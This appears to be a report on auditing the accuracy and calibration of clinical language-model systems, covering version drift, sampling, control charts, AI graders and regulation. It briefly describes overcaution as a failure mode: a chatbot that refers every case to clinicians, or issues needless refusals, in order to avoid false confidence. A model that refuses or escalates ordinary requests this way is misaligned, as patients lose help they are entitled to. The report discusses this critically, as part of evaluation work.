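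Overall accuracy can hide a change in the type of error. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 extracted events such as deaths and hospital stays from the same 321 call transcripts on three dates.

| Date | Agreement with human labels | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
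| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

Agreement was almost the same on the first and last dates, but by April 2025 GPT-4 missed about twice as many events and raised far fewer false alarms, which would be a serious change for triage.

*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* found similar instability in treatment advice. Between April 2024 and March 2025, Gemini changed its answer in 7 of 12 cases, Copilot in 5 and ChatGPT in 4. The changes moved some answers closer to guidelines and others further away. Chatbots' answers can also vary from day to day, so updates may not explain every change.

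These studies measured accuracy, and a change in accuracy affects calibration only if confidence scores don't change to match. Comparisons between models show that calibration can also change a great deal. In tests by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, GPT-4o's average confidence was 12.5 points too high and GPT-5's was 1.9 points too low. If a hospital corrected GPT-4o by subtracting 12.5 points, then switched to GPT-5 without refitting the correction, its scores would be about 14 points too low, and it would send many good answers for unnecessary review. After the opposite switch, it would release answers that a clinician should have reviewed.

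Suppliers seldom publish the calibration figures a hospital would need. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) examined the technical reports for major models released since GPT-4, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that none reported calibration.

It is also hard to predict which answers an update will make worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied this in five pairs of open models. On one set of 3,000 general questions, the new model's confidence predicted this fairly well (AUROC 0.82 to 0.85). No other signal was consistently better, so a hospital can't just recheck a few suspicious answers after an update.

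The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests repeating a benchmark regularly or running an open model on the hospital's own computers, where nobody else can change it. A hospital can also ask for a dated version of a commercial model, though the supplier may eventually withdraw it. Before any planned update, the hospital can run both versions on a fixed set of local cases with known answers. This catches changes in the model before they affect patients, but the hospital still has to audit real use to detect changes in its patient population.

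### The steps of an audit

1. For every case, log the input, the answer, the confidence score, the model version and the route, meaning whether the system released the answer or sent it to a clinician.
2. Draw a random sample from each route.
3. Obtain a verified outcome for each sampled case.
4. Estimate accuracy and calibration overall, and by specialty, patient group and confidence band.
5. Compare the results with limits set before launch.
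6. Act on any result outside the limits.

The log should also include the prompt, the threshold in force, any missing data and the clinician's action. Without the prompt and model version, the hospital could see that performance fell in March but not that a developer had changed the prompt that same week.

Setting alert limits in advance prevents people from explaining away a bad result. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends a written plan, prepared before deployment, that lists the baseline performance, the alert limits, how often reviews will take place and who is responsible. The plan should also specify when the hospital would return to an earlier version or retire the system.

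Each group needs a separate estimate because a stable average can hide a failure in one of them. In the running example, the system is much less accurate on preventive medicine than on skin disease. If the share of skin questions grew while accuracy on prevention fell, the average might not change.

A hospital that uses one language model for several jobs can also group errors by the skill involved. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues for this because the same weakness may cause only a few errors in each job. For example, a tendency to drop details from summaries could affect discharge letters, visit notes and patient instructions, but auditors who review each job separately might dismiss it as rare.

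### Weighting the sample

Hospitals usually know most about the cases that clinicians review, which can badly distort an audit. In the running example, the system released 600 answers and deferred 400. Suppose clinicians check all the deferred answers but only a random sample of 60 released ones.

| Route | Answers | Checked | Right among those checked | Each checked answer represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
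| Deferred | 400 | 400 | 260 | 1 answer |
| Released | 600 | 60 | 54 | 10 answers |

Pooling the checked answers gives 314 right out of 460, or 68%. That is far too low, because the doubtful answers make up 87% of the sample but only 40% of the system's work. The remedy is to weight each checked answer by the inverse of its chance of selection:

accuracy = (260 × 1 + 54 × 10) / (400 × 1 + 60 × 10) = 800 / 1,000 = 80%

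Calibration must be calculated with the same weights. In the unweighted pooled sample, average confidence is 81%, so the system seems overconfident by almost 13 points. The correct, weighted gap between confidence and accuracy is 8.5 points.

An audit of only the deferred cases would be even worse, because it would include none of the errors that reached patients without review. Complaints and incident reports would miss many of these errors too, because many patients who get a wrong answer never find out. The hospital therefore has to set aside some reviewers' time to check answers that nobody has questioned.

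The weights work only if the hospital draws the sample at random and knows each answer's chance of selection. If clinicians choose which released answers to check, they will probably pick the odd-looking ones, and weighting cannot reliably correct for that.

### How many answers to check

The 60 released answers in the example are too few to show that something is wrong. The system's stated accuracy for them was 95% and 54 (90%) were right, but a system that really was 95% accurate would make six or more errors in 60 answers about 8% of the time.

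The usual formula for the number of answers needed is

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the claimed accuracy and p₁ is the lower accuracy the hospital wants to detect. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For 95% and 90%, this comes to about 150 answers.

| Claimed accuracy | True accuracy | Answers to check |
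|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | About 45 |
| 95% | 90% | About 150 |
| 95% | 93% | About 820 |
| 99% | 98% | About 790 |

The hospital would raise an alarm at 13 or more errors in 150. Because errors come in whole numbers, this rule has a false alarm rate of 3.9% and detects a true accuracy of 90% about 75% of the time, slightly less often than the formula predicts.

The hospital needs a different calculation for dangerous errors because it hopes to find none. If 300 randomly chosen answers contain no such error, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because at a true rate of 1% the chance of seeing none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. One error among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

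Each subgroup needs its own sample. Checking 150 released answers in each of 20 specialties requires 3,000 answers, and a full calibration curve for each specialty would require many more. A hospital with few cases can test the release band often and draw the whole curve once a year. It could also sample the riskiest groups more heavily, provided it weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

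### Repeated testing and control charts

A 3.9% false alarm rate is reasonable for a test that is run once. If the hospital ran the test every week, it would get about two false alarms a year even if the system never changed, with an 87% chance of at least one. If it tested 20 specialties weekly at the 5% level, it would average one false alarm a week, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

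A control chart deals with this by using a stricter limit. The hospital plots the error rate each week around the expected rate, p, and investigates if a point goes above

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 5% and 150 answers a week, the limit is 10.3%, or 16 errors.

| Alarm rule | False alarms if 5% of answers are wrong | Weekly chance of an alarm if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or more errors | About two a year | 75% |
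| 16 or more errors | About one in five years | 43% |

The stricter rule takes longer to detect a real problem, a little over two weeks on average. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on what harm the errors could cause in the meantime.

Slow drift can stay below the weekly limit for months. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can detect it by adding up small excesses. Each week, the hospital subtracts an allowance, say 10, from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. If every week has 12 errors, no single week reaches the limit of 16, but the running total reaches 10 after five weeks and triggers an alarm set at that level.

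According to *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a short period captures recent changes but may include too few patients, while a long one mixes old conditions with new. The paper's COVID-19 model used the latest 2,000 patients, but a small clinic might need several years to see that many.

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should test separately for changes in the data and for a fall in performance. A change in the data can be harmless, and performance can fall even if the data look the same, as when a new guideline makes a previously correct answer wrong.

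### Late and disputed diagnoses

An audit has to wait until outcomes are known. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the outcome was usually known within 1 to 3 days for deterioration on the ward, but only after 2 to 8 weeks for outpatient diagnosis. If the 1,000 questions in the running example arrived every day, the system would release 33,600 answers in eight weeks. If the error rate had risen from 5% to 10%, about 1,700 extra wrong answers would be released before the first audit could be done.

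Early results can also mislead, because obvious cases get a diagnosis sooner than difficult ones. The hospital should give every sampled case the same follow-up period, such as 30 days, and report unresolved cases separately. Dropping them would probably make the system look better than it is.

Signals that can be measured without knowing the diagnosis can give an earlier warning. Kopanitsa found that missing and delayed inputs increased before or while calibration worsened. In Systems A and B, the gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. For a language model, a hospital could also track the average confidence score, the share of answers the model defers and the mix of questions.

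A change in a model's input data does not by itself show that patients are at risk. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* monitored hospital data with a 14-day moving window and found no shift when two hospitals introduced a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to detect heart attacks. It did find shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. A warning from the inputs is therefore a reason to check some of the model's answers quickly.

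Some outcomes remain disputed no matter how long the hospital waits. Van Calster and colleagues describe seven expert radiologists who checked 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. In Shi and colleagues' study, trained annotators disagreed on 8.1% of labels, even though they were only recording what patients had said on the telephone.

Labelling errors can look like drift. Suppose graders mark 5% of right answers as wrong and 5% of wrong answers as right. A system that is 95% accurate would then appear 90.5% accurate, close to the fall that the 150-answer test is meant to detect. Two clinicians should therefore grade each case independently, without seeing the confidence score, and a third should settle disagreements. The hospital should also track how often the first two disagree, since a change in the graders could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the system.

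### AI graders

Another language model can grade far more answers than clinicians can, but the hospital then has to measure the grader's errors. Suppose an AI grader passes 920 of 1,000 answers and fails 80. Clinicians check a random 100 of those it passed and find 97 right. They also check all 80 that it failed and find 24 right. The estimated accuracy is

0.92 × 0.97 + 0.08 × 0.30 = 91.6%

Clinicians have checked 180 answers instead of 1,000. The estimate is less precise than one from a full check, and it depends heavily on the 100 passed answers they checked, because each error found among those represents about nine in the whole set.

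A large set of judgements can provide less independent evidence than it seems to when many of them concern the same cases. *NPCBench* (2026), a test of AI on cancer of the upper throat, compared AI graders with physicians' judgements on 1,013 criteria, but these came from only 54 answers about six cases. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the graders would do on other patients.

A grader can also agree with people and still be wrong. The model that Shi and colleagues trained agreed with human labels on 92.1% of questions about surgery, but the model and the human labelers had access only to the telephone calls. A committee that also had medical records determined which patients had undergone a heart catheter test. The committee agreed with the model 53.2% of the time and with the human labels 56.4% of the time. Many calls never mentioned surgery, which probably explains much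 of the gap. A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnosis was right needs later test results rather than a second opinion on the same text.

Graders drift as well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that how severely graders marked essays changed with all five model updates it studied, in no consistent direction. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three updates on research proposals. After one of them, the new grader gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments about each. A hospital reading a few of those comments would probably have thought the grader was working.

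Zhang and Yang propose testing a new grader on a fixed set of examples, using about 200 gradings, before relying on it. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, a correction is enough. If the examples now rank in a different order, the old and new scores are not comparable, and the hospital has to grade the old cases again. If the new grader gives nearly every example the same score, the hospital should not use it. Their examples were not medical, so a hospital would need its own set.

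### Who monitors, and what it costs

Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

*State of the AI* describes a radiology department that monitors the AI tools it has built itself. Software emails staff when a tool fails or uses too much memory, and other staff report problems through a ticket system. Each week, the team uses dashboards and control charts to review usage, failures and changes in the data. Most of this can run automatically because it doesn't require knowing patients' diagnoses.

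Verified outcomes take much more work to obtain. For *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, three physicians judged each of 1,280 patient messages, or 3,840 judgements before they settled any disagreements. According to the study, its system will probably need periodic recalibration, so some of that work would recur.

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* reports paying expert evaluators $9.17 per assessment. It estimates that checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that price. The paper concludes that human checking is unsustainable in the long run, but its estimate assumes that someone checks every answer. At the full $9.17, checking a random sample of 150 answers a week would cost about $72,000 a year, or twice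 that with two graders. The sample size needed for a given precision barely depends on how many answers the system gives, so auditing is relatively cheap for a national service and expensive for a small clinic. Small clinics could pool their audits if they use the same model, prompt and threshold, but pooled results could hide a problem at one clinic.

### Responding to a failed audit

The right response depends on what has gone wrong.

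| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Scores are too high, but still rank answers well | Raise the threshold, then recalibrate |
| Scores rank answers worse after an update | Return to the earlier version |
| Errors are concentrated in one specialty or patient group | Send that group to clinicians |
| Nearly every answer gets the same score | Send all answers to clinicians |
| Patients are at serious risk and reviewers can't cope | Suspend the system |

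Raising the threshold is the quickest fix because it needs no new model or correction. It helps only if higher scores still mean fewer errors. In the running example, the released answers already have the highest score, so any higher threshold would send all 1,000 to clinicians. A hospital that had audited by specialty could keep releasing the skin answers and send only the rest to clinicians.

Recalibration takes longer because it requires recent cases with known outcomes. If only the prevalence has changed, adjusting the intercept is enough. Kopanitsa's Systems A and B would also have needed a new slope. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked better than the other strategies it tested. Davis and colleagues advise against a fixed annual or twice-yearly schedule because drift can be rapid. Before recalibrating, the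 hospital should check whether acting on the system's advice prevented the predicted illness, because lowering the scores could then do harm.

Going back to an earlier version works only if the supplier still offers it and the update caused the problem. If the patients have changed, the old version will fail too.

Suspending a diagnostic system is sometimes the safest choice. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many alerts. Wong and colleagues think any health system that uses such alerts has a responsibility to be able to assess them and switch them off quickly. Staff need to know in advance who can switch the system off at night and how to work without it.

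The hospital should also use its log to find patients who may have received a wrong answer. For example, if the audit shows that headache advice has been unreliable since an update on 3 March, staff can contact the patients who have received it since then, starting with those told to stay at home.

Restarting should require stronger evidence than the absence of an alarm. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) proposes releasing a group of answers only if the 95% lower confidence bound on their accuracy meets the target, and returning to full review if problems appear. It calculates the bound with the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. With a 95% accuracy target and 150 checked answers, this rule allows at most three errors, whereas the alarm in the earlier test goes off at 13. If there are 4 to 12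 errors, the hospital needs to check more answers, because it hasn't shown that the system is failing or that it is safe to restart.

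## What regulators require and propose

Few of the tests, thresholds and audits described so far are legally required. Medical device law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom requires manufacturers to show that a device is safe and works as intended, but most of what regulators have written about calibration is advice or a proposal.

| Rule or document | Status in December 2026 |
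|---|---|
| US device law | Binding on manufacturers |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support, January 2026 | Not binding; explains how the FDA reads the law |
| FDA-authorised change control plan | Binding for the device it covers |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI, August 2026 | A request for comments |
| EU medical device law | Binding on manufacturers |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk medical devices | Law, but these duties do not apply yet |
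| UK medical device regulations | Binding on manufacturers |

### When software counts as a device in the United States

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, on four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings.
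2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
3. It supports or advises health professionals.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that advises patients can't use this exemption. It may still fall outside device law if its maker doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment, and OpenAI says it doesn't intend ChatGPT Health for either.

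The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. In the 2022 version, it expected exempt software to offer a list of options and treated a single specific recommendation as a sign that the software was a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

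Makers of exempt software do not have to show the FDA that its confidence scores are accurate, because the law relies on clinicians to check the software's reasoning. This safeguard is weak if clinicians perform as they did in the CORA experiment, where doctors could check citations but still missed most of the system's errors.

### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before it makes a significant change to a device. The FDA can approve specified changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes each change, explains how it will make and test the change, and assesses the risks. A plan could, for example, let a manufacturer refit Platt scaling every three months and use the new correction only if it passes a stated test on cases not used for the refit.

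Updates to an outside supplier's language model are harder to plan for, because the manufacturer may not know what will change or when. The law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), reports that the FDA has asked which contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect such updates.

### The FDA's discussion paper

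The FDA's most detailed ideas on calibration are in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes. Formal policy may be years away. Covington points out that the main guidance followed years after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices in general.

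Regulators have few precedents for generative AI in medical devices. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses it in a regulated way. The insulin app UpDoc comes closest, but a fixed algorithm sets the dose.

The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm an incorrect output could do. On the scale of independence, software can give information, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised, gives these examples from the paper:

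| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to a recommendation would not lower its risk. Advice to patients may count as riskier than the same advice to clinicians, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that even a plain measurement can carry significant risk if the user cannot check it.

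According to Covington, the FDA does not explain which generative AI functions are devices, how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how these levels relate to the three existing classes of medical device.

### Calibration as a safety test

The FDA compares its approach to testing with the way doctors qualify. Nobody tests a doctor on every case they might meet, and nobody can test a chatbot on every possible message. A manufacturer would instead test the finished device, with its prompts and safeguards in place, on a range of abilities. Innolitics lists ten:

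| Area | Ability | Examples of what the tests would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | False reassurance, under-escalation and over-escalation |
| Safety | Staying within its purpose | Manipulation by users, but also needless refusals |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence on contested or outdated information |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines and drug interactions |
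| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Follow-up questions and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses by weight and implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Plain language and automation bias |
| General reliability | Consistency | Repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
| General reliability | Performance in subgroups | Age, dialect and literacy |
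| Independent action | Planning and use of tools | Human approval before irreversible steps |

In this scheme, false confidence is itself a safety failure, even if the device's overall accuracy is high. The models in earlier studies were also overconfident about ordinary exam questions with an agreed answer, so a test limited to contested or outdated information would miss many unsafe confident errors.

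Testing these abilities together makes it harder for a chatbot to pass by being too cautious. A chatbot that sent every case to a clinician would never express false confidence, but it would fail on needless refusals, and one that sent every patient to the emergency department would fail on over-escalation. ChatGPT Health would have had trouble because it was too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others.

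A reviewer who counts both unneeded visits and missed emergencies still needs to know how many unneeded visits are as bad as one missed emergency. Every escalation threshold depends on that ratio. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA for objective criteria that reflect the possible harm from each type of error.

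According to *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), the main advantage of benchmarking is that shared benchmarks would let the FDA compare devices on the same questions.

According to Innolitics, the FDA warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data, may have become too easy, or may not represent real patients. Any of these problems could make a device look better calibrated than it is.

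### Testing with patients and monitoring after release

Because benchmarks can't show how a device performs in a clinic, the FDA also proposes "clinical confirmation". Innolitics lists five ways to do this, from the least to the most demanding:

1. Run the device on past patients' records.
2. Run it during real care, but hide its output from the people giving the care.
3. Test it on actors playing patients.
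4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

Running the device with its output hidden is especially useful for calibration because the manufacturer can collect confidence scores and outcomes where clinicians will use the device, then correct the scores before any patient depends on them.

When there is no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. According to Digital Health Insights, it is unclear how an average-clinician standard would fit with legal liability for harm. Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA also raises the possibility of testing the clinician and the AI as a team. This would show whether the clinician catches the device's errors, which testing the device alone cannot do.

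Wilson Sonsini describes three kinds of monitoring after release. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. The manufacturer could also monitor for drift in the patient population, the data or the model, with limits set in advance. Repeated benchmarks would not detect a change in the patient population, so they cannot replace the other two methods.

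### Less evidence before approval?

The most disputed idea is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if a manufacturer did more monitoring afterwards.

Innolitics, a consultancy that has lobbied for this change since 2024, strongly supports it. It argues that a study before approval covers one version of a model and one group of patients, and costs money before the developer has any revenue, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to the companies that would benefit, but its point about unpredicted failures is sound. Coleman (2026) likewise observes that AI devices often do well in testing but less well on patients whose data differ from the development data.

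Relying on monitoring after release exposes patients to risk while the evidence is collected. Suppose a system releases 600 answers a day, one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, and clinicians check a random 150 a week. They would take almost seven weeks, on average, to find the first dangerous error, and by then about 28 would have reached patients. Testing the system on 3,000 realistic cases before release would find about three such errors without exposing any patients. Monitoring is therefore better suited to detecting changes in a device's performance than to discovering how dangerous a new device is.

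The evidence before approval is already thin, so a regulator that relaxed its requirements would be starting from a low level. The FDA's public list had more than 1,250 AI devices in July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024 (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). A 2026 review of 1,357 authorised AI devices found that three (about 0.2%) had been evaluated on patient-centred outcomes. The others may still be effective, since a device can have good evidence of accuracy without a study of whether patients do better.

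The FDA may also need new legal powers to enforce the proposed monitoring, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*. FDA guidance already allows data gathered after approval to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to grant approval on that basis.

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposes concentrating extra surveillance on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm. This would save effort on low-risk tools, but it is hard to know which language-model tools are predictable without monitoring them first.

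### What the comments asked for

The FDA accepted comments until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by a device's independence and the consequences, but does not support using these factors to assign devices to legal categories. It warns that sharp boundaries between risk levels would encourage companies to design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk. It also prefers tests of specific tasks to a general claim of "competency", which could suggest that a device has human-like ability.

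The Chamber also opposes treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it. It gives the reasonable example that information to discuss at a future appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a drug dose now. However, in the trial by Bean and colleagues, people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct diagnoses from a chatbot's suggestions. When a patient acts without a clinician, nobody else is likely to catch an error.

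ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, wants the FDA to compare a device with the care patients would actually get without it. It argues that in some rural and poor areas, the alternative is a wait of months or no care (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

Whether this comparison favours a device depends on who uses it. Suppose people choose the right level of care 60% of the time alone, 75% with a chatbot and 90% after seeing a doctor. Someone with no access to a doctor gains 15 percentage points from the chatbot, but someone who uses it instead of a doctor loses 15. The chatbot does more good than harm only if the first group is larger. A manufacturer that relies on the rural comparison should show that its users lack other care.

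### Who should answer for errors

Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action also called for manufacturers to be accountable.

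The American Medical Association gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties in a brief described in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The association argues that protecting patients requires all of them to answer for their part.

Dividing responsibility for calibration makes sense because different parties control different causes of error. Only the developer can measure a model's calibration before sale and report changes to it. The hospital chooses where to use the system, sets the threshold and decides how many reviewers to employ. A clinician can be held responsible for ignoring a test result that contradicts the AI, but has little control over an overconfident score and may have only a minute to check the AI's answer.

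Smaller hospitals may not be able to do their share of the auditing. Even if they pool their audits, each still has to obtain diagnoses for its own patients. If nobody pays for that work, the audit will not be done, even if a rule makes the hospital responsible for it.

The FDA can settle only part of this because it regulates manufacturers and their devices, not the practice of medicine, and US courts decide most compensation claims under state law. Covington explains that, under the discussion paper, the device manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product even when another company supplied the language model. Model suppliers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models.

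### The European Union

EU device law already applies to diagnostic AI. Manufacturers must provide clinical evidence, show that software performs reliably for its intended use, and monitor it after sale. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess it.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds further duties. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires assessment by a notified body. Most diagnostic AI therefore qualifies. The main duties that affect calibration are these:

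| Subject | Who has the duty | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Developer | An appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, with the level and the measures stated in the instructions |
| Human oversight | Developer | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
| Human oversight | Hospital | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority |
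| Monitoring | Developer | A plan for collecting and analysing performance data after sale |
| Monitoring | Hospital | Monitoring in line with the instructions, and reports of risks to the developer |

Unlike the FDA's paper, the Act places duties directly on hospitals that use AI. It mentions automation bias but does not require anyone to measure how many errors the human reviewers catch. A hospital could meet the wording of the rule by appointing trained reviewers, even if those reviewers missed most wrong answers. In the Pakistani trial, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors.

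The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, so a manufacturer does not need two separate approvals and can combine the paperwork.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2027 for AI in medical devices, and from August 2, 2026 for a separate list of high-risk uses that includes emergency patient triage. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2, 2028 at the latest for medical devices and December 2, 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. On either timetable, the duties do not yet apply to AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk requirements would apply to them through device law rather than directly. Manufacturers therefore need to check the current text before planning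 around these dates.

A new EU directive on product liability explicitly treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. An injured patient will have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when the technical evidence is too difficult for the patient to obtain. Either side could use a record of confidence scores and outcomes as evidence.

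### The United Kingdom

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. There is no separate law for medical AI. Since June 2025, stricter rules in Great Britain have required manufacturers to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents more quickly. These rules cover all medical devices and do not mention calibration.

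The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test how to assess new AI devices. In September 2025, the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on future rules for AI in healthcare.

### No numerical standard for calibration

None of these laws, guidance documents or proposals sets a maximum ECE, a minimum AUROC for confidence scores or a limit on unsafe confident errors. An FDA advisory committee on generative AI came closest to asking for such figures when it recommended that evaluation before approval include uncertainty estimates, error rates and the severity of errors. It also noted that manufacturers may struggle to provide this information when they use another company's model.

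A single limit on expected calibration error (ECE) would be a poor rule, because a device could meet it by giving every answer the same confidence, and a manufacturer could change the result by grouping the scores differently.

A limit on errors among released answers would be more useful, but it would have to be much stricter for advice to stay at home than for advice to go to the emergency department. A regulator could instead specify the measures, patient groups and confidence bounds that a manufacturer must report, and require the manufacturer to justify its limit for each use. If the AI Act's duties take effect as written, developers of high-risk systems will have to state accuracy measures in their instructions, but the Act does not specify whether these must include a measure of calibration.
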